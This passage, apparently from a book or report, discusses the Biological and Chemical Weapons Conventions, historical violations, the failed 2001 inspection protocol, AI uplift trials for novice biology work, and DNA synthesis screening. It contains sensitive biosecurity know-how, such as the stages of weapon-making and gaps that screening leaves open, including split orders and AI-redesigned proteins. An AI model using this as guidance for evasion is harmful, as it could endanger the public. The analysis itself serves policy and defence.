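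Deterrence explains part of the restraint, especially between the superpowers. It doesn't explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or why the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, since neither opponent had nuclear weapons. The weapons may have had little military use there, or leaders may have thought using them was wrong or feared how other countries would respond. Deterrence also doesn't prevent all fighting between nuclear powers. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

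Agreements have contributed to non-use in more modest ways. The superpowers set up a direct line between their leaders after the Cuban crisis and later agreed to give notice of missile launches. Limiting the number of owners also reduces the risk of use. In the earlier invented example, the chance that at least one of nine independent owners uses the weapon within 50 years is 36%. It would rise to 71% with the 25 owners Kennedy warned of.

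The political scientist Kenneth Waltz would have rejected that calculation. He argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, because states that can destroy one another become cautious. If he was right, each new owner could reduce the risk from the others instead of adding to it. But caution among leaders does not prevent false alarms, such as those in the superpowers' warning systems caused by a training programme in 1979 and a faulty satellite in 1983. Each new owner would need warning systems and officers at least as reliable as those of the superpowers.

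## The ban on biological weapons and its violations

The states that agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons did not provide for inspectors. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a state's accounts, but this method fails for biological weapons because their main ingredient grows. A microbiologist can turn a vial of bacteria into kilograms within days, and can kill the whole culture with bleach before an inspector arrives.

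### What the convention forbids

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the legality of an agent depends on its purpose, a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The convention therefore has no list of forbidden organisms. The criterion applies to amounts as well as types. A hospital may keep botulinum toxin, for example, because doctors inject tiny amounts to treat muscle spasms, but it would struggle to justify keeping ten litres. The convention separately bans weapons and delivery equipment, with no exception for protective work.

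If the convention banned only a list of organisms, a state could evade it by altering one slightly. The general-purpose criterion prevents this by banning agents according to their intended use, but anyone who suspects a violation must then judge what a laboratory is for. The convention also does not mention research. Scientists may study how a pathogen causes disease, and governments disagree about where research ends and weapons development begins.

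The convention had 189 members in December 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Its support unit has four posts, and its yearly budget was about $1.4 million around 2020 and is still in the low millions. By comparison, the chemical weapons inspectorate has roughly 500 staff and about €80 million a year.

In place of inspections, members send each other annual declarations about their laboratories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. More than 110 of the 186 members did so in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025). Nobody checks these declarations. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not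 a suspicious factory. No international body can rule on whether a member is complying.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, then expanded its own weapons programme soon after signing it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made drugs and vaccines and gave cover to laboratories working on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), estimate that the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Most national programmes had fewer than 100 people and never possessed an effective weapon. Ken Alibek, who ran a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan, later said the plant could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime mobilisation.

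The best public clue came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a city with a military microbiology institute, where people began dying of anthrax in April 1979. At least 66 died. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals, which can cause anthrax, and the KGB removed the hospital records. American officials publicly raised suspicions in 1980, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned for the ban, for years found the meat explanation plausible.

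Meselson led a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue and notes from 42 autopsies, which showed the chest damage caused by inhaling the spores. The team interviewed relatives to find out where the victims had spent their days. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the institute, and farm animals had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed the wind had blown that way on 2 April. Tainted meat, by contrast, would have sickened people wherever they ate it. In 1994 the team concluded that the institute had released spores into the air, probably less than a gram.

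This established where the spores came from, but other governments relied on insiders to learn why the institute had them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year and ordered an end to it. British and American teams visited several civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the misjudgement of this programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

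South Africa is the other early member proven to have violated the ban. It joined in 1975, and in the 1980s its security services ran a small programme aimed mainly at the regime's opponents.

### How inspectors found Iraq's weapons

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, so its weapons work in the late 1980s was not strictly a violation by a member. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to disarm and sent in teams with far greater powers than any treaty had given inspectors. Iraq admitted only to a little defensive research and described its main production plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory.

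The inspectors made their breakthrough with commercial records. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, while Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. It still denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The inspectors had the production plant at Al Hakam destroyed in 1996.

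Accounting can work for biology if inspectors count what a programme buys instead of the organisms it grows. But Iraq imported its growth medium in suspicious amounts from companies that kept records, whereas a country with a large pharmaceutical industry could hide 39 tonnes of it among ordinary purchases. Even in Iraq, inspectors with a Security Council mandate took four years to get the first admission, and the full admission came after a defection.

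Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the weapons in 1991, but it had lied so often that few governments believed it. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. This claim was based largely on the account of one Iraqi informant, who had made it up. After the invasion, American investigators found no such laboratories and no stocks of biological weapons.

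### Accusations without proof

That mistake is a reason to be cautious about current accusations, most of which rest on secret intelligence. The table lists the proven cases alongside the main current claims. The American claims come from the State Department's April 2025 report.

| Accused state | Claim | Evidence in public |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, until 1992 | Proven: huge offensive programme | Yeltsin's admission, defectors, autopsies, visits |
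| Iraq, until 1991 | Proven: filled bombs and warheads | Import records, Iraq's admissions, UN inspections |
| Russia | US says it has an offensive programme and violates the convention | Renovation of a former Soviet weapons institute; incomplete declarations |
| North Korea | US says it has an offensive programme and violates the convention | General technical ability; no declaration since 1990 |
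| Iran | US says it has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Toxin research at institutions with military links |
| China | US has concerns about toxin research, and doubts that China destroyed an earlier programme | Military work on marine toxins; two old production sites missing from declarations |
| United States | Russia says it did weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories | Contracts and lists of pathogens that fit public-health work |

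The case against Russia is the strongest current one, because outsiders know what its military institutes did before 1992 and have never seen them stop. But renovating an old institute does not show that anyone makes weapons there. The State Department concedes that it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted research from work the convention would prohibit. It also says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its old programme, which is a much weaker claim than saying the programme exists.

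Russia's accusation concerns laboratories in Ukraine that received American money under a programme to secure dangerous pathogens after the Cold War. In 2022 Russia called a consultative meeting of BWC members, which reached no agreed conclusion, and then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained. The UN's disarmament chief said that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the UN had no mandate to investigate one. Russia's evidence was poor, but the convention has no neutral inspectors who could have cleared Ukraine and the United States.

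A newer accusation shows how governments get around this gap. In February 2026 Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) calls poisoning highly likely. Russia denies it. The evidence is more specific than any public evidence about the suspected weapons programmes, but it comes from the accusing states' own laboratories.

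Toxins fall under both the biological and the chemical convention. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) points out that the five governments alleged a breach of both but pursued only the chemical one. The chemical convention has the obvious advantage of an organisation with laboratories and investigators. Russia's representative to that organisation replied that epibatidine belongs under the biological convention and that the organisation cannot discuss it, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026). His argument is weak, since the chemical convention covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin. Accepting it would have moved the complaint to the biological convention, which has no investigators.

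### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the BWC spent more than six years trying to create such investigators. From 1995 they drafted a protocol under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits from an international staff, and admit investigators if another member made a serious accusation. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of about 210 pages. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said that amendments could not fix it. Other governments also had reservations, including Russia, which wanted lists of agents with threshold quantities that would have weakened the general-purpose criterion. But only the United States refused outright, and the talks collapsed.

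American officials mainly doubted that the visits would catch anyone. A hypothetical example shows how far they were right. Suppose that each declared site has a 5% chance of a visit in any year, and that visitors to an illicit site have a 30% chance of noticing something wrong. A state that misuses one site for ten years has only a 14% risk of exposure. If it misuses ten sites, the risk is 78%. Such visits would probably miss a small programme but have a good chance of exposing one on the Soviet scale, unless the state kept all its weapons work at undeclared sites. Supporters of the protocol answered that a cheating state would have to do that, which would be expensive and make any discovery much harder to explain away.

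The second objection was that visitors would learn about American biodefence (the work on vaccines, detectors and protective equipment) and so discover what the country could not defend against. Supporters replied that the draft let the host control what visitors saw, and that allies with their own defence programmes, such as Britain, were willing to accept it. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small production plant from commercial parts, and had declared neither. The officials responsible considered this a legitimate way to study the threat. Critics replied that the clause on weapons and delivery equipment makes no exception for defence. This undeclared work explains why the government wanted secrecy and why other countries might want visits.

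Drug companies feared for their trade secrets. A visitor who identified a production strain or saw the settings on a fermenter might give a competitor the result of years of work. The answer was again managed access, which lets a company cover equipment, switch off screens and refuse samples during a routine visit. Britain and several other countries had tried this in practice visits and considered it workable. The companies also regularly admitted drug regulators, although an international team is more worrying to them than a regulator from their own government.

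The last objection concerned exports. The United States and its partners in the Australia Group, an informal body of exporting countries, refuse to sell certain equipment and pathogens to buyers they distrust. Iran and other developing countries argued that the BWC entitled them to access to biology for peaceful purposes, and they wanted the protocol to limit such refusals. American officials feared that the protocol would undermine these export controls. Other members of the Australia Group replied that the draft let each government decide on its own exports.

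Critics accused the United States of inconsistency for calling the protocol both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for honest states. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and disclosure shows that both complaints can be true. No level of inspection is then acceptable, a situation Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". But Britain and other countries with advanced drug industries judged the intrusion acceptable, so the technology alone does not explain the American refusal. The US government also thought it would gain little from inspections whose results it doubted.

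### How the chemical industry accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also uses a general-purpose criterion, but adds three lists of chemicals. The first contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. The second contains chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ink. The third covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors concentrate on the lists of the most dangerous chemicals, and plants that handle only small quantities are exempt from routine inspection. The lists guide inspections, but the general criterion also bans any unlisted poison that someone makes as a weapon.

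The chemical companies helped to write these rules. They wanted to repair their bad public image and preferred one international system to a variety of national ones. Staying outside also had a drawback, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. To protect trade secrets, inspectors can set their instruments to recognise only chemicals relevant to the convention, so a test can detect mustard gas without revealing a company's new pesticide.

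A similar test might look for the genes of known pathogens in a fermenter. It would be less conclusive, because vaccine makers have good reasons to grow pathogens and an engineered organism might not match the reference set. Chemical warfare also takes tonnes of material that somebody has to make and store, whereas a biological programme may keep only a few vials and a plant that can begin production when war comes.

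The chemical convention has achieved far more disarmament than the biological one. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them all under inspection. Russia, with the largest stock, finished in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023. The total covers only declared stocks. According to The Insider, the British government said after Navalny's death, in which frog toxin is suspected, that Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons, despite claiming in 2017 that it had.

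Syria is the worst failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it did not declare everything it had. Its forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and they used chlorine several times. Chlorine has too many civilian uses to be taken away. Investigators established who was responsible, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. The strongest penalty the convention's members imposed was suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021.

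The Novichok cases exposed a different weakness. Soviet chemists had developed these nerve agents in secret, and they were not yet on any of the lists when somebody used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Skripal survived, but a woman who later came across the discarded poison died. The inspectorate's laboratories confirmed the substance, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Members added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019. In 2020, laboratories found another Novichok agent in Navalny, who survived that attack. Members can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none ever has.

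Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, counts thousands of deaths from chemical weapons since 1993, despite the ban and the general view that these weapons have little military value. OPCW inspectors could still document the violations and oversee the destruction of most of Syria's stockpile, which nobody could have done for a hidden biological arsenal.

### Revulsion or uselessness

States have used biological weapons far less than chemical ones, even though biological weapons have been more weakly policed. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use. States may have used these weapons so rarely because people find them repugnant and have outlawed them, or because armies find them useless.

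Cross and Carus favour the view that biological weapons are of little military use. Infection takes days to work, the weather can ruin an attack, and a contagious disease may spread back to the attacker. Many programmes began because an influential scientist thought germs could become weapons, and only afterwards looked for a military purpose. France, Britain and the United States gave up their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons. Governments readily agree to ban a weapon they don't want, so on this view the treaty is mostly a result of the weapon's low value. Cross and Carus grant that norms matter somewhat, and take the secrecy around every recent programme as a sign that governments fear the political consequences of exposure.

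The number of biological weapons programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, so the new law did not quickly reduce the number. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime, so the later decline doesn't show that governments found the weapons useless.

Non-use also doesn't show that the weapons don't work, because revulsion would stop states from using them too. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread infectious agents over very large areas. When President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, his advisers doubted the weapons' value to a country with nuclear arms. But they also worried that poorer states would learn from American work how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so they must have thought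 the weapons could work. The Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons and still maintained its enormous biological programme for decades, though Cross and Carus note that outsiders know very little about how it planned to use the results.

To tell whether the norm against these weapons or their uselessness explains restraint, one would need cases in which only one of the two changes. Assassination comes close, because a toxin that is hard to trace is useful to a security service. Cross and Carus report that governments have kept using biological agents for this purpose despite the ban. Syria's use of gas against rebels and civilians without masks fits the same pattern. In both cases the norm did not prevent use, although it gave the perpetrators a reason to deny it. Internal records would help more. Evidence that commanders expected an attack to succeed but refused on legal or moral grounds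 would strongly support the norm as the explanation, while records of officers rejecting the weapons after disappointing trials would favour uselessness.

If states avoid biological weapons mainly out of revulsion, better weapons need not lead to more programmes. But if they avoid them mainly because the weapons are useless, a pathogen that an attacker could aim and control would remove that restraint. The convention would then be seriously tested for the first time by states that want the weapons it bans, which makes Cross and Carus's explanation less reassuring than their forecast.

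Cross and Carus forecast that a new biological arms race is highly unlikely. They argue that past races involved weapons that rivals could see and count, such as battleships and missiles. A state with biological weapons hides them, so they bring no prestige and deter nobody. Rivals also cannot tell how much they would need to match them, because large programmes rely on plants that fill weapons only when war comes. Cross and Carus add that Russia's accusations against the United States have not led any third country to start a programme, and that the number of suspected programmes is at a historic low of two, or four counting Iran and China.

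The count of suspected states is unreliable. Cross and Carus themselves write that intelligence services are largely incapable of detecting small covert programmes and badly underestimated both the Japanese and the Soviet ones. A low count may therefore mean that there are few programmes or that they are well hidden. This weakens the claim that few states are working on such weapons, but not the argument against an open race, because states can't race against something they don't know about. Cross and Carus think the more likely dangers are assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, where an attacker can hope to escape blame.

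### Negotiations up to December 2026

In 2022 the BWC's members put verification back on their agenda after 21 years. They created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention, with compliance, scientific advice and international assistance among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, and two further sessions in February and August 2026 ended without one.

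In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work. Software might compare scientific publications, purchases, shipping records and satellite images with what a state has declared, much as inspectors in Iraq compared imports of growth medium with what hospitals needed.

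Such a system would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 out of 10,000 laboratories worldwide are making weapons, and that the software flags 90% of those but also 1% of the rest. It would flag about 104 laboratories, of which only four or five would be making weapons. Visiting 104 laboratories is much easier than visiting 10,000, but the convention has no inspectors to do it. A state could also use similar software to check whether its own secret purchases looked suspicious.

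The proposal has not produced an agreed system. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's daily account of the August session, mentions no American plan for such a system among the texts under discussion. Guthrie does record the United States questioning language about "legally-binding" verification measures. The draft report would create another working group, open to all members, to discuss verification, so even if these talks fully succeeded, members would still be negotiating about inspectors.

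The plan for scientific advice is further along. Experts serving in a personal capacity would assess developments in biology, with temporary groups for particular subjects, and report every year to a review group of the members. In August the delegates settled how often the experts would report but still disagreed about how to choose them. Their advice could give 189 governments, many of which send a single delegate to Geneva, a shared account of what has become possible, but it cannot establish whether a state is breaking the ban.

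By the end of the August session the delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text, at least informally. That figure overstates their progress, because every agreement is provisional until the whole report passes. Guthrie says Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, but the United States also held up several passages, including one that would let donors other than member states pay into a fund for assistance. The dispute over exports that troubled the 2001 protocol has also returned. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states still want easier access to materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales.

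The group's final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and its report is due to go to a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) expects the chemical and biological agreements to be the next to disappear unless arms controllers change course quickly. Failure in December would not by itself end the BWC, which has no expiry date and would still bind every member. But Guthrie doubts that governments would pay for another four years of such talks. He reports that some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would be better, and he calls the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. Because that protocol bans only the use of such weapons,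 it could support investigations of attacks but not of the laboratories and factories that prepare them.

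## Genetic engineering and the points where misuse could be stopped

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, so much depends on whether making a biological weapon still requires something that a government or a company can withhold. Somebody who has read how to make a virus still has to make it, grow enough of it and get it to the victims. But because pathogens occur in nature and multiply by themselves, the pessimists' claim that a weapon takes only knowledge is closer to the truth for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons, where it is false.

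### From knowledge to weapon

The work falls into five stages, and new technology has helped with some of them much more than with others.

| Stage | What it takes | What has become easier |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowing which agent to make and how | A great deal. Many gene sequences are public, and AI can explain the literature and propose designs |
| Materials | A living sample or synthetic DNA, with cells, chemicals and equipment | A great deal. Companies make DNA to order, and some laboratories can print their own |
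| Practical skill | Carrying out procedures by hand and working out why they failed | Some. Gene editing simplifies certain steps, and AI can give advice |
| Production | Growing the agent in quantity and keeping it potent | Little |
| Delivery | Infecting the intended victims | Little, though a contagious agent spreads by itself |

Gene editing lets a scientist change an organism's genes at chosen places, so it mostly helps people who already have the organism and some training. DNA synthesis, which makes DNA chemically from a written sequence, can replace the natural sample, so locking up the world's samples of a virus is no longer enough to keep it from people who know its sequence.

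AI has had its clearest effect on design. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported in August 2026 that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. Earlier that year OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

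A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which stages get easier. If a group has an independent 30% chance of completing each of the five stages, it has about a 0.24% chance of completing them all. A tool that guaranteed success at the information stage would raise this to 0.8%, while one that doubled the group's chances at every stage would raise it to nearly 8%. Real stages are not independent, since a group that is good at one is probably good at the next. Even so, AI that only answers questions adds much less danger than AI that also helps with laboratory work.

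### Would engineering make these weapons useful?

Armies have mostly regarded biological weapons as slow, unreliable and dangerous to their own side. The political scientist Yelena Biberman and the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno argue in The Hastings Center's *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race* that advances in genetics are overcoming the obstacles that made such weapons impractical. They point to AI-assisted gene editing, artificial viruses that carry genes into human cells, and custom-made proteins. Macartney (2023) adds in *Biological threats have evolved for the worse, and we are not prepared* that genetic modification may produce weapons with narrower targets.

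Biberman and Moreno also show that governments are interested in genetic engineering as a weapon. In 2012 Vladimir Putin said that future weapons, some of them genetic, would be as effective as nuclear weapons but more politically acceptable. In 2016 American intelligence described genome editing as a potential weapon of mass destruction. A 2020 Chinese military textbook lists "specific ethnic genetic attacks" as a possibility.

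Interest in these techniques doesn't prove that anyone can use them this way, though, and the two writers don't say which technique would address which drawback. A virus that infected fewer bystanders would be safer for the attacker, but infection would still take days and the weather could still ruin an airborne attack. An army would also want to test the virus before relying on it, and could hardly test it on people without risking exposure.

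Biberman's solo paper, *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, makes a different argument, which holds even if genetic weapons are of little use in battle. These weapons could take countless forms, an attack might leave no visible sign, and the victim might never learn whom to retaliate against, so threats of retaliation would prevent very little. She concludes that states need a formal verification system for the BWC. But a weapon that is hard to detect and trace is also hard for inspectors to find, and she writes that biological programmes are harder to track than nuclear ones. Her premises better support supply controls and defences, which work without anyone identifying a weapons programme.

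The usual reply to such warnings is that practical skill still limits most attackers. This argument is weak for states, which can train people and wait, but much stronger for small groups. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI changes what small groups can do.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (AI systems that answer questions in text) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests.

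Together, the tasks simulated building a virus from its gene sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 others (6.6%). The gap is far too small to show that AI made any difference. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also did so about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

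Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Their model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The main comparison was also weak, because fewer participants finished than the 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group they had expected. With so few finishers, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

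One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work is easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the models also made mistakes, especially when participants asked which DNA fragments and chemicals to use. Analysts from SecureBio and RAND read the transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. They concluded that missing hands-on skill may not have been the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring, because a better model could well give fewer wrong answers, even though it wouldn't give users hands-on skill.

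The trial also cannot show how much AI helps experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Nor does it cover models newer than those released in August 2025, when it was already running. But success was easier in the trial than it would be in real life, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

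AI developers also test their own models for biological risk and publish the results in system cards. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 publications from OpenAI and Anthropic among their examples of strong performance on tests of biological knowledge. These results are the companies' judgements of their own products. They can cover newer models than the trial did, but a high score on a knowledge test doesn't show that a novice with the same model could do the work.

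### Screening DNA orders and customers

If AI keeps improving at the first stage, controls at the second become more valuable. A supplier of synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a design made on a computer still has to be physically produced, and that DNA suppliers are one of the few choke points in that process. Screening serves the aim of no spread, but it does little against a state that can make its own DNA or anyone who starts from a living organism.

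American screening was voluntary from 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. The government later made it a condition of federal research money, then withdrew that rule in May 2025 and promised a better one. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

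When the new policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. The policy also obliges them to confirm who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and store their records for eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and go without it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

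Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further objections that American researchers shared with the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that an attacker could split an order among suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part. A future president could also rewrite the policy.

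A law would last longer and could cover every customer. Bills in both houses of Congress would move toward such a law. The Senate's version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Major American suppliers support a law for the whole market because it would remove the advantage of competitors that now save money by skipping the checks. Drug companies took almost the opposite position on BWC inspections in 2001, but screening exposes none of a supplier's secrets to foreign inspectors.

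The danger posed by one careless supplier depends on what happens when other suppliers refuse an order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that nine in ten of those would catch a particular order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. If a refusal has no consequences, he can try elsewhere, and after five attempts his chance is about 81%. If the first refusal leads to his arrest, it stays at 28%. Reporting refused orders is therefore as important as recognising dangerous ones. But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can go straight to one of them. Sentinel Bio also wants disclosures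 to leave attackers unsure where an order might get through.

Screening software also needs constant maintenance. In October 2025, researchers showed, in computer tests only, that some proteins redesigned by AI could evade it. Screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared.

American rules cannot stop customers from ordering abroad. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count, and Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American market-access rules could spread screening without a treaty, since foreign companies would adopt it to keep American customers. Suppliers that sell only in their own countries would not have that incentive. ChinaTalk therefore proposes adding screening to American-Chinese talks on AI, because it is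 narrow and cheap and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

### Control of synthesis machines

Some laboratories no longer need a DNA supplier because they own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. The obvious control is to build screening into the machine. Under the new American policy, a federally funded laboratory may buy a synthesiser only if it blocks any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify.

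Only a handful of companies need to change their designs for this to work, but all of them must do it. A manufacturer in a country without such rules could sell unrestricted machines to anyone its government allowed. Another gap is that the policy covers only new machines and, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out, merely encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old ones back. A machine sold without controls stays uncontrolled until it wears out, whereas a supplier that starts screening protects every order from then on.

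### Limits on data and design models

Controls could also apply earlier, to biological data and the models trained on it. A developer can leave dangerous viruses out of a biological design model's training data, restrict who may use the finished model, or block certain requests. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of genomes. Data owners could require people to apply for access to the most sensitive experimental results instead of posting them online.

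In the United States, such restraint is mostly a matter of company policy. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity beyond one programme for listed pathogens, according to Legis1 (2026). AI-designed DNA is therefore left to a patchwork of guidance and self-governance. President Biden signed an order in February 2024 to stop the sale of bulk genetic and health data to certain countries, but it was meant to limit what foreign governments could learn about Americans and does not cover data on pathogens.

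These controls are the easiest to undermine. If one capable developer publishes an open-weight model, others can copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. ChinaTalk recommends concentrating on DNA suppliers instead, partly because China's AI industry relies more on open models than America's does. Withholding data works better for new results than for old ones, since the gene sequences of many known pathogens have been public for years.

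### Oversight of laboratories

The people best able to misuse biology already work in it. Laboratory oversight means licensing the sites that hold dangerous organisms, vetting their staff, and reviewing risky experiments before they begin. The US Federal Select Agent Program handles licensing and vetting for a list of pathogens and toxins. For research outside that list, the main means of control is again federal funding. In May 2025 the White House ordered a revision of its policy on dual-use research within 120 days, but by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the revision was complete.

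Elsewhere the rules are often weaker. Biberman cites Global BioLabs, a project that maps laboratories built for the most dangerous pathogens. It counted at least 69 worldwide, including some under construction or planned. Of the 27 countries that have them, only one had effective oversight of dual-use research in 2023. A scientist whose project is turned down in one country may be able to do it in another, and an infection that escapes from a laboratory there can still reach the first country.

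Oversight can stop a careless scientist or a malicious employee, but not a government that has ordered its own laboratories to make a weapon, because the overseers work for that government.

### Investigating a suspicious outbreak

When prevention fails, investigators can still try to establish what happened. They compare the pathogen's genes with known strains and map where the victims were when they fell ill, as Meselson's team did at Sverdlovsk. This supports the aim of preventing use, since a state has less reason to attack in secret if it expects to be identified.

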